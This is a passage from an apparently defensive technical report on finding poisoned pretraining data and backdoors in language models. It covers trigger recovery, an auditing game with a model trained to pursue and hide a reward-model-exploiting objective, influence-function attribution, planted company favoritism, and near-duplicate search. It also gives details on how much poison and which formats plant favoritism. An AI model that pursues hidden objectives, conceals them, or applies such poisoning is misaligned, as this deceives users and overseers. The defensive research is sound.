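In the guessing test, the researchers had put the true trigger on the list of candidates and already knew which behavior to look for. A real searcher may lack both advantages. A list of single tokens also doesn't cover phrases, and 24,000 tokens can form about 8 × 10²¹ sequences of five. The approach looks more practical for finding favoritism, because a list of companies, politicians and states is much shorter than a list of possible phrases. In one group of the ToxScreen models, mentioning a particular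 famous person triggered the model to write negatively about that person.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find part of a trigger without running the model. A statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's weights ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the top-ranked token is often part of the trigger phrase. The method worked on 12 of 14 models whose early layers the attacker had left untouched, and on 10 of 12 whose early layers the attacker had retrained on clean data as camouflage. It failed every time the attacker trained the model specifically to defeat the statistic. A single token may also be too common to search for by itself, so the searcher would still have to work out the rest of the phrase.

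### An auditing game with access to the data

The best test of searching training data without a known trigger or entity is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's responses during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks and not to reveal why.

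Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three received its weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million text sequences labeled as pretraining data. About 450 of those sequences, or 0.01%, consisted of the invented documents. The fourth team could only prompt the model.

| Team | Access | Time until it found the cause | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
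| 2 | Model and data | 11 hours | 31 hours |
| 3 | Model and data, with one tool forbidden | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | Prompts only | Not found after more than 14 hours | More than 70 hours |

All three successful teams solved the puzzle by finding the invented documents. Teams 1 and 2 used a *sparse autoencoder*, which Team 3 was not allowed to use. This tool separates a model's internal activity into many features and shows which training texts activate each one most. A member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at the features the sentence activated, and found one whose top examples were the invented documents.

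Team 3 found the invented documents by keyword. The team started the model's replies with words such as "I should remember not to mention", and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for those terms, but just before doing so, it searched for an unusual character name from another part of the training data and found one of the invented documents. This worked because the language model that wrote those documents tended to reuse names.

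Marks and colleagues later tested how well searching the data alone would have worked. Of the documents containing "reward hack", one in seven was invented, compared with one in four for "Python" together with "CamelCase" and fewer than one in 400 for "movie" and "recommend". Embedding search did better. When the query was the sentence that Team 1 had given the model, it ranked an invented document 20th out of 4.5 million. The embedding model had no access to the model under investigation, so Team 1 could have succeeded with an ordinary search of the data.

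These searches would be much harder in a full corpus. The invented documents made up one sequence in 10,000, but only one document in 60 million is poisoned in the reference corpus. If clean documents matched "reward hack" at the same rate, only about one match in 36,000 would be poisoned. The document that ranked 20th would have around 63,000 clean documents ahead of it. Marks and colleagues think keyword searches are unlikely to be useful on real pretraining data.

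Other features of the game helped the searchers. The invented documents explained the hidden objective outright, and each sequence contained several of them, so finding one revealed more. The teams also knew they were looking for something wrong with the model. The comparison between teams is rough because they differed in size and background, and Team 4 consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic.

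In the follow-up searches, queries that described the model's odd habits often found the invented documents, but queries that gave examples of the habits usually didn't. For instance, the model ended its poems with a verse about the poem itself. Its fine-tuning data contained no demonstrations of this, and it had learned of the habit from documents that described it. Searching only for poems with such endings would have missed those documents. Similarly, someone tracing a model's favoritism toward a company might search for praise and miss a document that only says AI models tend to favor the company. Bouaziz and colleagues have shown that an attacker can plant a behavior using text that never displays it. A query based on the behavior may then match none of the poison.

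## Tracing a behavior back with gradients

Training-data attribution scores each document by how much it contributed to a model's output, even if the two share no words or subject. It could therefore find poison that a text search misses, such as documents that plant a behavior without displaying it.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested a similar case. Models fine-tuned on code with security flaws can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers took 6,000 flawed code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and scored each by how similarly training on it and training on the harmful answers would change the model. A random flawed example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time in one model and 60.4% in another; guessing would give 50%.

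The scores show a connection that isn't visible in the text, but they are imprecise. If 13.5% of the clean documents in the reference corpus outscored a typical poisoned one, about 2 billion documents would rank above it.

### The influence score

A model's *loss* on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that text, so a lower loss means a higher probability. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training lowers the loss on a document by moving the parameters a small step opposite to the gradient of that loss.

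An *influence function* uses gradients to estimate how much a document contributed to an output:

1. Calculate *q*, the gradient of the loss on the suspicious output.
2. Calculate *d*, the gradient of the loss on the training document.
3. Multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A positive total means that a training step on the document would also make the suspicious output more likely.
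4. Adjust for how strongly the rest of the training data resists that change.

The adjustment uses the *Hessian*, *H*, a table that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, even a small change in the parameters makes the model worse on many other documents, so one document can have little effect. Weighting by the inverse of the Hessian shrinks the score in those directions:

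influence = *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *d*

Suppose a model has only two parameters and *q* is (1, 2). Document A has the gradient (4, 0) and document B has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 4 and B scores 2. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, A's score falls to 0.4 and B's stays at 2. The first parameter might affect something that nearly all documents share, such as basic grammar.

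Koh and Liang adapted influence functions from statistics to deep learning in 2017. The method avoids retraining the model without each document in turn, which nobody could do for 15 billion documents.

The exact formula is also impractical, since the Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter model has 64 quintillion entries. Most methods therefore compress each gradient by *random projection*, which replaces its long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random mixtures of them. This roughly preserves the result of multiplying two lists together. Two of the methods below are TrackStar, introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), and LoRIF, from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026).

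| Method | Gradients | Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Full or compressed | Ignored |
| TRAK | Compressed | Estimated from the compressed gradients |
| EK-FAC | Full, recalculated for each batch of queries | Approximated layer by layer |
| TrackStar | Compressed and scaled to equal length | Estimated from the gradients of documents and queries |
| LoRIF | Compressed twice | Reduced to its strongest directions |

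Compression makes the scores less accurate but much faster to compute. Li and colleagues compared several methods on a small GPT-2 model with 232,585 training sequences. They retrained the model on random halves of the data and checked how well each method predicted the results. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.39 for EK-FAC and 0.34 for LoRIF at its best setting. For 487 queries, EK-FAC took 20 hours and LoRIF took less than five minutes.

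### A query for favoritism

A single flattering answer is a poor query for tracing favoritism. Its gradient reflects everything that makes the answer likely, including its grammar and the conventions of product reviews. The searcher can isolate the preference with the same kind of sentence pair that researchers use to measure favoritism, in which only the name differs:

preference = log P(sentence praising company A) − log P(same sentence with rival B)

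The searcher uses the gradient of this difference instead of the gradient of a single output. A document that makes both versions more likely by the same amount then scores zero. Averaging over many sentences and several rival versions reduces the effect of any one wording.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of subtraction in *Under the Influence*. They trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. Comparing the models in each pair showed which outputs depended on those sentences. They then checked whether they could use influence scores to find the sentences in a sample of about 5 million.

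For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten results contained the pattern, but for another the best figure was 30%. For facts, no method did better than 35%. The subtraction was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns. For the other two and for facts, using the correct sentence alone gave a fairly similar ranking.

In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top results for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. A favoritism query could produce the same kind of error by returning pages that merely mention the company, because frequent mentions also make its name more likely in a sentence of praise. The searcher could subtract the same difference for a critical sentence, which should cancel out the effect of frequent mentions.

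No choice of query can separate planted praise from sincere praise with the same wording, however, because both have the same gradient.

### One gradient per document

The searcher needs a gradient for every document in the corpus. Calculating one takes about as much computation as a training step, so calculating them all takes about as much as training the model on the corpus once. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example, that would cost another $93 million.

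Using a smaller model takes less compute. Li and colleagues processed 2.2 million fine-tuning examples with a 7-billion-parameter model in 68 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, cutting each example off at 1,024 tokens. At that pace, the reference corpus would take about 464,000 GPU-hours, or 19 days on 1,000 chips. That is roughly four times the estimate for having an 8-billion-parameter model read every document. The searcher also can't use just any small model, because it must have the planted behavior itself.

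Newer software is faster and can handle larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that their software runs on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. They also ran attribution on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 chips. Their speed tests used 512 training sequences, so the computation needed to cover a whole corpus is still a problem.

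The searcher can save the gradients and reuse them for later queries, but only in compressed form. At two bytes per number, the full gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model would take 16 gigabytes per document, or 240 million terabytes for the reference corpus.

LoRIF compresses the gradients in two steps. The gradient for one of the model's weight matrices is itself a matrix, which random projection might first reduce to 32 rows and 32 columns, or 1,024 numbers. LoRIF then approximates that smaller matrix with a column of 32 numbers and a row of 32, or 64 numbers in total. Multiplying each number in the column by each number in the row gives back the approximate matrix.

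The storage needed depends on what counts as a layer. People often describe a model as having 32 layers, meaning 32 *transformer blocks*. In LoRIF, a layer is a single weight matrix, and a block typically contains seven of them. The table gives the storage for 15 billion documents:

| What is stored | With LoRIF's second step | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix for each of 32 blocks | 61 terabytes | 1 petabyte |
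| All seven matrices in each block | 430 terabytes | 6.9 petabytes |
| Scaled up from the measurements of Li and colleagues | 590 terabytes | 12 petabytes |

The measured figures are higher because some matrices are wider and keep more than 32 numbers on one side. Even so, 590 terabytes is under six times the size of the suffix array for exact-string search, and a company that trains on 15 trillion tokens can afford to store that much. To reduce storage and computation, Reddy and colleagues used only the last four blocks of their model, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

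The more compact format loses information. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the single column and row captured only about 31% to 39% of the variation in each compressed gradient. Li and colleagues got better results by starting with a larger compressed matrix and still keeping one column and one row. To compare settings, they trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more likely the queried output became. The larger matrices doubled that increase but would need about 4.7 petabytes of storage for the reference corpus.

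Each new set of queries also requires reading all the stored gradients. Li and colleagues needed 36 seconds to score 1,000 queries against their 2.2 million examples. At that rate, 15 billion documents would take 67 hours on one machine, or about four minutes split across 1,000 machines.

### The largest searches so far

Chang and colleagues appear to have published the largest search of this kind. They scored an entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens, in 365 million passages, for an 8-billion-parameter model. Earlier studies of large models had searched samples of the corpus. Later work has used larger models but not larger corpora. Li and colleagues used models of up to 70 billion parameters and scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for the largest.

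The reference corpus has 94 times as many tokens as the one Chang and colleagues searched. TrackStar reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers, so storing the reference corpus's gradients at two bytes per number would take about 2 petabytes.

The searches used factual questions, such as which country Carleton College is in. TrackStar was best at finding passages that affected the model's answer, but BM25 keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly, for example by making a common name or type of answer more likely. Influential passages stated the fact more often as model size and the amount of training text increased.

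Chang and colleagues also showed that a method that works on a few hundred texts can fail on millions. Their score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result, so a method that always ranks a correct result first scores 1. TRAK scored 0.401 when it had to find the right sentence among about 300 candidates, and 0.001 among 19.6 million. The researchers attribute most of this drop to details of how TRAK calculates and scales gradients, which TrackStar changes.

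### Many documents for one fact

Poisoned documents usually repeat the same lesson in different words. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well attribution works with such repetition. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each fact from.

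The main tests used 50 facts, and the researchers varied the number of documents about each from 1 to 50. If a fact had 50 documents, they counted how many appeared in the top 50 results. For the invented functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout.

The researchers then added *distractors*, one-line documents that copied the wording of the question but described a different function. These reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero at every level of repetition and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 still worked well because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents.

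Yu and colleagues traced the failures to *dilution*. A document's score combines the scores of all its tokens, but only a few tokens contain the fact. The rest add noise, which can outweigh the signal from those few.

The usual loss makes this worse. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds loss

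The gradient of the ordinary loss, −log *p*, equals the gradient of the *log-odds loss*, −log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), multiplied by 1 − *p*. If the model has learned a planted answer well enough to give it a probability of 99%, this factor is only 0.01. For a random token predicted with 50% probability, the factor is 0.5, fifty times as large. With the ordinary loss, the tokens that best show what a document taught can therefore contribute least to its score.

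The researchers used the log-odds loss, which removes the factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, typically ten. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the simple gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Either change alone raised recall to between 0.30 and 0.35, and both together raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the tests, the average gain from both changes ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product.

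The log-odds loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. The researchers removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on questions about those facts fell. When they removed the largest number of documents, accuracy fell by 8% if TRAK had ranked them with its original loss and by 40% if it had used the log-odds loss. Selecting only the top tokens made little further difference on this benchmark.

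The tests with invented facts used fine-tuned models, questions with one-token answers, and at most 10,000 documents, including distractors. The best number of tokens to keep varied, and someone tracing real poisoned documents has no known answers to tune that number on. A planted review may spread its praise over a whole paragraph, so keeping only ten tokens could discard useful evidence.

### Look-alike documents

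Keyword search did well in that benchmark because the documents shared rare words with the questions. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by replacing names in the documents, for example Microsoft with Google. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the keyword search method BM25 then placed 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while the best gradient method placed 63%. A simpler method that compared the model's internal representations did equally well without calculating gradients.

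Gradient methods have more trouble when other documents share the poisoned ones' style but not their purpose. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, then added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1 that summarizes precision and recall, the best gradient method's score for a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.70 to 0.52 when they added the look-alikes. A language model trained to recognize unsafe text stayed at about 0.82.

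Removing the 30 examples that the best gradient method ranked highest and then retraining produced a safer model, so the ranking was still useful. But sincere praise for a company resembles planted praise even more closely than a refusal resembles a harmful answer, and no one has trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of praise apart.

### When 249 documents remain

If 250 documents planted a behavior, a model trained without one of them will almost certainly still learn it. The true effect of removing any single document is therefore close to zero, even though removing all 250 would prevent the behavior. In the gibberish experiments, models learned the behavior from 250 documents but not from 100, so a searcher might have to remove dozens at once to see any change.

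Influence scores can reflect this redundancy too. Suppose *k* documents have the same gradient, with squared length *s*, and let *λ* be the curvature in that direction from everything else. If the method estimates the Hessian from the training gradients, each document's score is proportional to:

1 / (*k* × *s* + *λ*)

If *s* and *λ* are both 1, a single document scores 1/2, but each of 250 identical documents scores only 1/251 because the credit is split among them. An unrelated document can then more easily outrank them. In a very large corpus, *λ* may be much larger than *k* × *s*, so redundancy may matter less there.

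Yu and colleagues attribute their results to dilution, not to this sharing of credit. Their corrected gradient dot product found all 50 documents for each fact in the test described above. That method ignores the Hessian, so the documents don't share credit. It measures whether a document pushes the model toward the behavior, which can be true of all 250 documents even if no single one is necessary. This may be more useful for finding poison than an accurate estimate of the effect of removing one document.

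### Scoring groups of documents

*Group influence* is an estimate of the effect of removing a whole set of documents. The simplest version adds up the individual scores, but *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sum does not equal the effect of the group. If 250 documents are redundant, removing any one of them has an effect close to zero, so the sum would be far below the true effect of removing them all.

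A better estimate has to account for how the documents interact, but there are too many combinations to try. Fifteen billion documents form about 10²⁰ possible pairs, and far more groups of 250. The searcher therefore needs another way to choose groups, such as a shared website, account or date. This would catch an attacker who put all the documents on one site, but not an attacker who spread them over 250 sites.

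Another approach is to train many models on random parts of the data and compare them to see which documents matter. Li and colleagues trained 500 small GPT-2 models this way to test LoRIF. But random halves would be little help with 250 redundant documents, because each half would contain about 125 of them. Only about 1 in 1,000 halves would contain 100 or fewer, the number that failed to plant the gibberish behavior. Including or excluding entire websites would make the number of poisoned documents vary more, but only if they come from a few sites.

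A searcher who suspects one group of documents can test it directly by retraining the model without it. For an 8-billion-parameter model and the full reference corpus, that would take about 358,000 GPU-hours, or $1.9 million at AWS's August price. Resuming from a saved checkpoint would be cheaper, but could miss the effect of poisoned documents that the model trained on before the checkpoint.

Removing highly ranked documents doesn't always change the model much. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top 10% of documents by EK-FAC score reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse overall. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens. When the researchers targeted individual tokens during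 training instead, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. Toxic text is far more common than 250 poisoned documents, so these numbers don't apply to poisoning, but a high score doesn't prove that a document caused the behavior.

### Whether the scores measure causation

Researchers disagree about how well influence scores predict the effect of removing documents, and about whether the scores need to predict it. Sindlinger and colleagues list several reasons for doubt. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would lower the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The usual mathematical fixes change what the score measures. Even the true effect of removing a document is hard to measure, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance.

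Direct tests show at best a moderate correlation between gradient-based scores and the effect of removing an example from training. On a small task with 1,024 examples, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time and retrained with 50 different random starting conditions. LoRIF's scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

Some of the error comes from assuming the wrong rule for updating the model's parameters. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that follow the training run step by step instead of using only the finished model. Existing formulas assumed a simple update rule, but most developers use a more complex one called AdamW. The paper gives a formula for AdamW and compares the predictions of both formulas with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one update. In a GPT-2 model,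 the AdamW formula raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

In experiments on small image classifiers, the remaining error increased with the learning rate and with the amount of training after the example. If the same holds for pretraining, poison from early in a long run will be the hardest to trace. The method also needs records of the training run, which an outside investigator rarely has.

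Yu and colleagues question whether predicting the effect of removal is the right goal. They argue that because training is partly random, a method can agree with removal tests and still miss the documents that taught the model something. This position is reasonable for tracing, where the searcher wants a short list that contains poisoned documents and can check those documents by other means.

Matlin and colleagues distinguish evidence that data contributed to a behavior from evidence that changing the data changes the behavior. Proof requires the second kind, which takes a controlled experiment. An investigator could train otherwise identical models with and without the suspected documents, and repeat this to rule out chance. That would show that the documents can cause the favoritism, but not that someone planted them.

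### Cheaper substitutes

A small model can learn to imitate influence rankings, and then rank new documents without calculating gradients for each one. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained encoders to turn texts into vectors so that documents with high influence on a query have vectors close to the query's. The smallest encoder, with 68 million parameters, was 35 times faster than a gradient method run on the 4-billion-parameter model whose rankings it imitated, and 18 times faster than the same method run on a smaller stand-in model.

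The encoder lost little accuracy in their tests. In a pool of 10,000 examples containing 66 toxic ones and safe look-alikes, it scored 0.646 on the same kind of scale Jiao and colleagues used, compared with 0.659 for the best gradient method. It took about six minutes, including training, while the gradient method took 80. For the reference corpus, vectors of 512 numbers would take up about 15 terabytes, and the searcher could use the same fast indexes as for ordinary embedding search.

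Kachler and colleagues warn that the encoder performs significantly worse on data unlike its training examples. This is a serious weakness when searching for an unknown kind of poison. The encoder also copies the mistakes in the scores it learned from, and it treats each document separately. Another system they describe, AirRep, accounts for group effects but learns from thousands of small training runs.

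A searcher who knows the favored company can save money more simply by calculating gradients only for documents that name it. If 15 million documents do, this would take about 460 GPU-hours at the pace of Li and colleagues, or less than a day on 20 chips, and the compressed gradients would fit in 600 gigabytes. The method would have to rank a poisoned document above 99.99% of the clean ones to place it in the first 1,000 results. The shortlist would also leave out any poisoned documents that never name the company, which gradients might find but a keyword search cannot.

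## Favoritism planted in pretraining as a search target

A few hundred documents can plant a gibberish backdoor, but nobody has shown that so few can make a model favor a company. In the most detailed experiments on planted favoritism, thousands of short texts were needed to shift a model's preference by about ten percentage points, and clean fine-tuning removed most of that shift in the larger models. Someone searching for favoritism would probably have more poisoned documents to find than the 250 in the reference corpus, but each one could pass for an honest opinion.

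### Three pairs of rivals

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer Citroen to Renault, Boeing to Airbus and Pfizer to Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions and answers by hand, giving different reasons for the preference, such as safety, comfort or cost. They used 40 as poison and kept the other 20 for testing.

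The researchers planted one preference in each training run. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers scored each model's preference by swapping the names in the test answers.

Averaged over the three pairs, the clean 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the planted company 52.5% of the time, compared with 63.7% with 0.001% poison and 71.5% with 0.1%. After the team fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, the model with 0.001% poison chose it 53.6% of the time and the clean one 51.3%, which narrowed the gap between them from 11.2 points to 2.3.

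Fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models. At the highest share of poisoned data, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift in preference, while the two largest models kept less than 15%.

A gap of 2.3 points is hard to tell from chance. If each test were an independent yes-or-no result, distinguishing 53.6% from 51.3% with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 tests per model. Using the same tests for both models lowers that number, but the experiment had only 60. The score also measures which answer a model assigns a higher probability, not what it generates when a user asks for a recommendation.

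### Counting the poison

The same share means more poison for a larger model, because the larger models trained on more text. Multiplying each share by the number of training tokens gives the amount of poison in each run. Graf and colleagues don't make this calculation, so the first two columns below are estimates from their published shares, using 40 training tokens per parameter and about 50 tokens per planted text.

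| Poison tokens | Planted texts | Model size | Share | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 520 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 1,200 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 104,000 | 2,100 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 260,000 | 5,200 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 5,700 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
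| 520,000 | 10,400 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 12,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 million | 21,000 | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 2.8 million | 57,000 | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 104,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the shift closely follows the number of poison tokens. About 260,000 moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, even though poison made up a tenth as large a share of the larger model's data. The effect levels off with more poison. The five runs with a 0.1% share, which had 2.6 to 52 million poison tokens, all shifted by 18.6 to 20.7 points.

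This resembles the near-constant count in the backdoor experiments, but the evidence for it is weaker. The larger models were also trained on larger corpora, with more sincere text about Boeing and Airbus. No run varied the amount of clean text while keeping the model and the poison fixed, so the effect of that text is unknown. The reference corpus is nearly 300 times the size of the largest corpus tested, and no one has measured how much poison it takes to plant favoritism in a frontier model.

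The run with 0.001% poison in the largest model contained roughly 10,000 planted texts, about 40 times the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish attack. The smallest run had about 520, but it used a tiny model, and its 3-point shift may be noise. The two kinds of poison are closer in size when measured in tokens, because the 250 gibberish documents held 420,000 tokens. A few hundred long articles might therefore work as well as thousands of short comments, but these experiments used only short texts.

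The table also suggests that removing only part of the poison might achieve little. Deleting 90% of the poison from the 1.3-billion-parameter run at 0.01% would leave about as much as the 0.001% run had, so the shift before fine-tuning would fall only from 18.7 points to 11.2. Deleting 99% from the 0.1% run would reduce the shift from 19.0 points to the same 11.2. The effect declines gradually, so there is no clear number of planted texts that a developer can safely miss.

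### Why fine-tuning may weaken favoritism more than a backdoor

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Their backdoor, which makes the model produce one fixed command, survived clean post-training better in larger models. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare link between trigger and command through post-training.

The difference may depend on whether the fine-tuning data includes the kinds of prompts that elicit the planted behavior. Clean chat data never contains a rare trigger, but it often contains requests for advice and comparisons, and good answers to these tend to be balanced. A larger model may learn to give balanced answers more thoroughly and do so for Boeing and Airbus too.

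The experiments also differ in ways that could produce opposite trends by themselves. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same corpus, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, and fine-tuning may have restored what that text taught. Hu and colleagues also required only one success in 32 attempts, a standard that can reveal a weak trace that an average would hide. A fair comparison would plant both behaviors in the same models.

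The format of the poison also mattered. Graf and colleagues tried texts labeled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, texts labeled "Q" and "A", and texts with no labels. At a share of 0.1%, all three formats shifted the pretrained models by 17 to 21 points. The unlabeled texts look most like ordinary web text and are probably the hardest to find, but they had no measurable effect on the two largest models after fine-tuning. The remaining shift was 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest.

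Favoritism has lasted longer in other studies. The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived post-training, with no clear pattern by model size. Those preferences covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, so each comparison got about a million tokens if the researchers divided the poison evenly. The largest model in the newer experiments was trained on up to 52 million poisoned tokens for one comparison and still lost most of its preference, so the amount of poison can't explain the difference.

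Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter model on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, then fine-tuned it on English instructions. After training on 6,400 of these articles, the model gave more favorable answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, or on ordinary Chinese web pages, had weaker effects. The articles would have less influence in a normal corpus, because this model had little earlier training on Chinese and was trained on the articles at the end of pretraining, without other text mixed in.

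A developer who suspects planted favoritism should test the model both before and after fine-tuning. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the least poison, the preference was about five times as strong before fine-tuning as after.

### What a planted opinion looks like

One of the published poison texts is a question about whether Citroen or Renault cars are more comfortable, followed by an answer that Citroen's suspension and interiors set it apart. It contains no trigger or strange characters, and a satisfied Citroen owner could have written it. Zhang and colleagues argue that text like this would pass most filters, because it is in English and has none of the leftover web code or other flaws that filters check for.

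Suppose 15 million documents in the reference corpus mention a company, and 1% of those sincerely recommend it over a rival. If 10,400 planted recommendations were added, about one in 15 recommendations would be planted. Someone who read 50 recommendations would very likely see a planted one, but would have no way of knowing which it was.

The wording of a single document can't show whether its praise was planted, so a searcher has to look at what several documents have in common. One comment praising a car is just an opinion, but 200 comments making the same claim in nearly the same words, on unrelated websites within a few weeks, are a reason to investigate.

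### Finding near-copies

The poison in these experiments would have been easy to find this way, because each preference had only 40 texts, and each text had to appear about 260 times to reach 10,400 insertions.

Developers already look for repeated text because it wastes training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that first removes exact copies, then uses a method called *MinHash* to propose pairs of similar documents, and finally compares each proposed pair word by word. MinHash avoids comparing every document with every other:

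1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words.
2. Define the similarity of two documents as the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together.
3. Turn each sequence into a number with a fixed scrambling rule, and keep only the document's smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity.
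4. Repeat with many scrambling rules, which gives each document a short list of numbers.
5. Divide the list into bands, and compare two documents only if all the numbers in at least one band match.

With *b* bands of *r* numbers each, the chance that the method proposes a pair with similarity *s* is:

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, used eight bands of eight. By the formula, this setting proposes a pair with a similarity of 0.9 about 99% of the time, a pair at 0.8 about 77% of the time, and a pair at 0.5 only 3% of the time.

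Small edits can push short texts below these levels. A 40-word comment contains 36 five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle changes five of them, which lowers the similarity to 0.76. Changing four words that are far apart lowers it to 0.29, and the chance of a proposal falls to about 1 in 2,800. Using 32 bands of two would raise that chance to 93%, but it would also propose about 8% of pairs that share only one sequence in twenty, which could be far too many to check in a corpus with 10²⁰ possible pairs.

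Deduplication can also miss planted comments, because pipelines usually compare whole pages. If two 700-word pages share a 40-word comment and nothing else, their similarity is below 3%. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes the general point that repeated content often covers only part of a document, and that lowering the similarity threshold risks removing pages that are otherwise unique. Whole-page comparison is probably why removing duplicate documents made no difference to planted comments in the filtering tests by Graf and colleagues.

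A searcher can instead look for repeated passages, with the same kind of suffix array used for exact-string search, or extract the comments from their pages and compare them separately. Passage searches often ignore repeats shorter than 50 tokens, about the length of the planted texts here, so the searcher would have to lower that limit and accept more false alarms.

After finding one planted comment, the searcher can measure what fraction of it appears in each of the other pages, so the surrounding text doesn't affect the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses this kind of check to find test questions inside long training documents.

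### When the wording varies

Real copies of a text can differ widely, as old newspapers show. American local papers used to print the same news agency stories, often shortened, and scanning has since added errors. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) had people identify the copies among thousands of front-page articles. Two copies of the same story had an average similarity of only 0.23, measured by shared five-word sequences.

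The researchers scored how well different methods grouped the copies, from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. A MinHash-type hashing method scored 73.7, and an embedding model trained to recognize copies scored 91.5. The embedding model processed 10 million articles in under 12 hours on one GPU. At that pace, 15 billion documents would take about 18,000 GPU-hours, although finding each document's closest matches gets slower as the collection grows.

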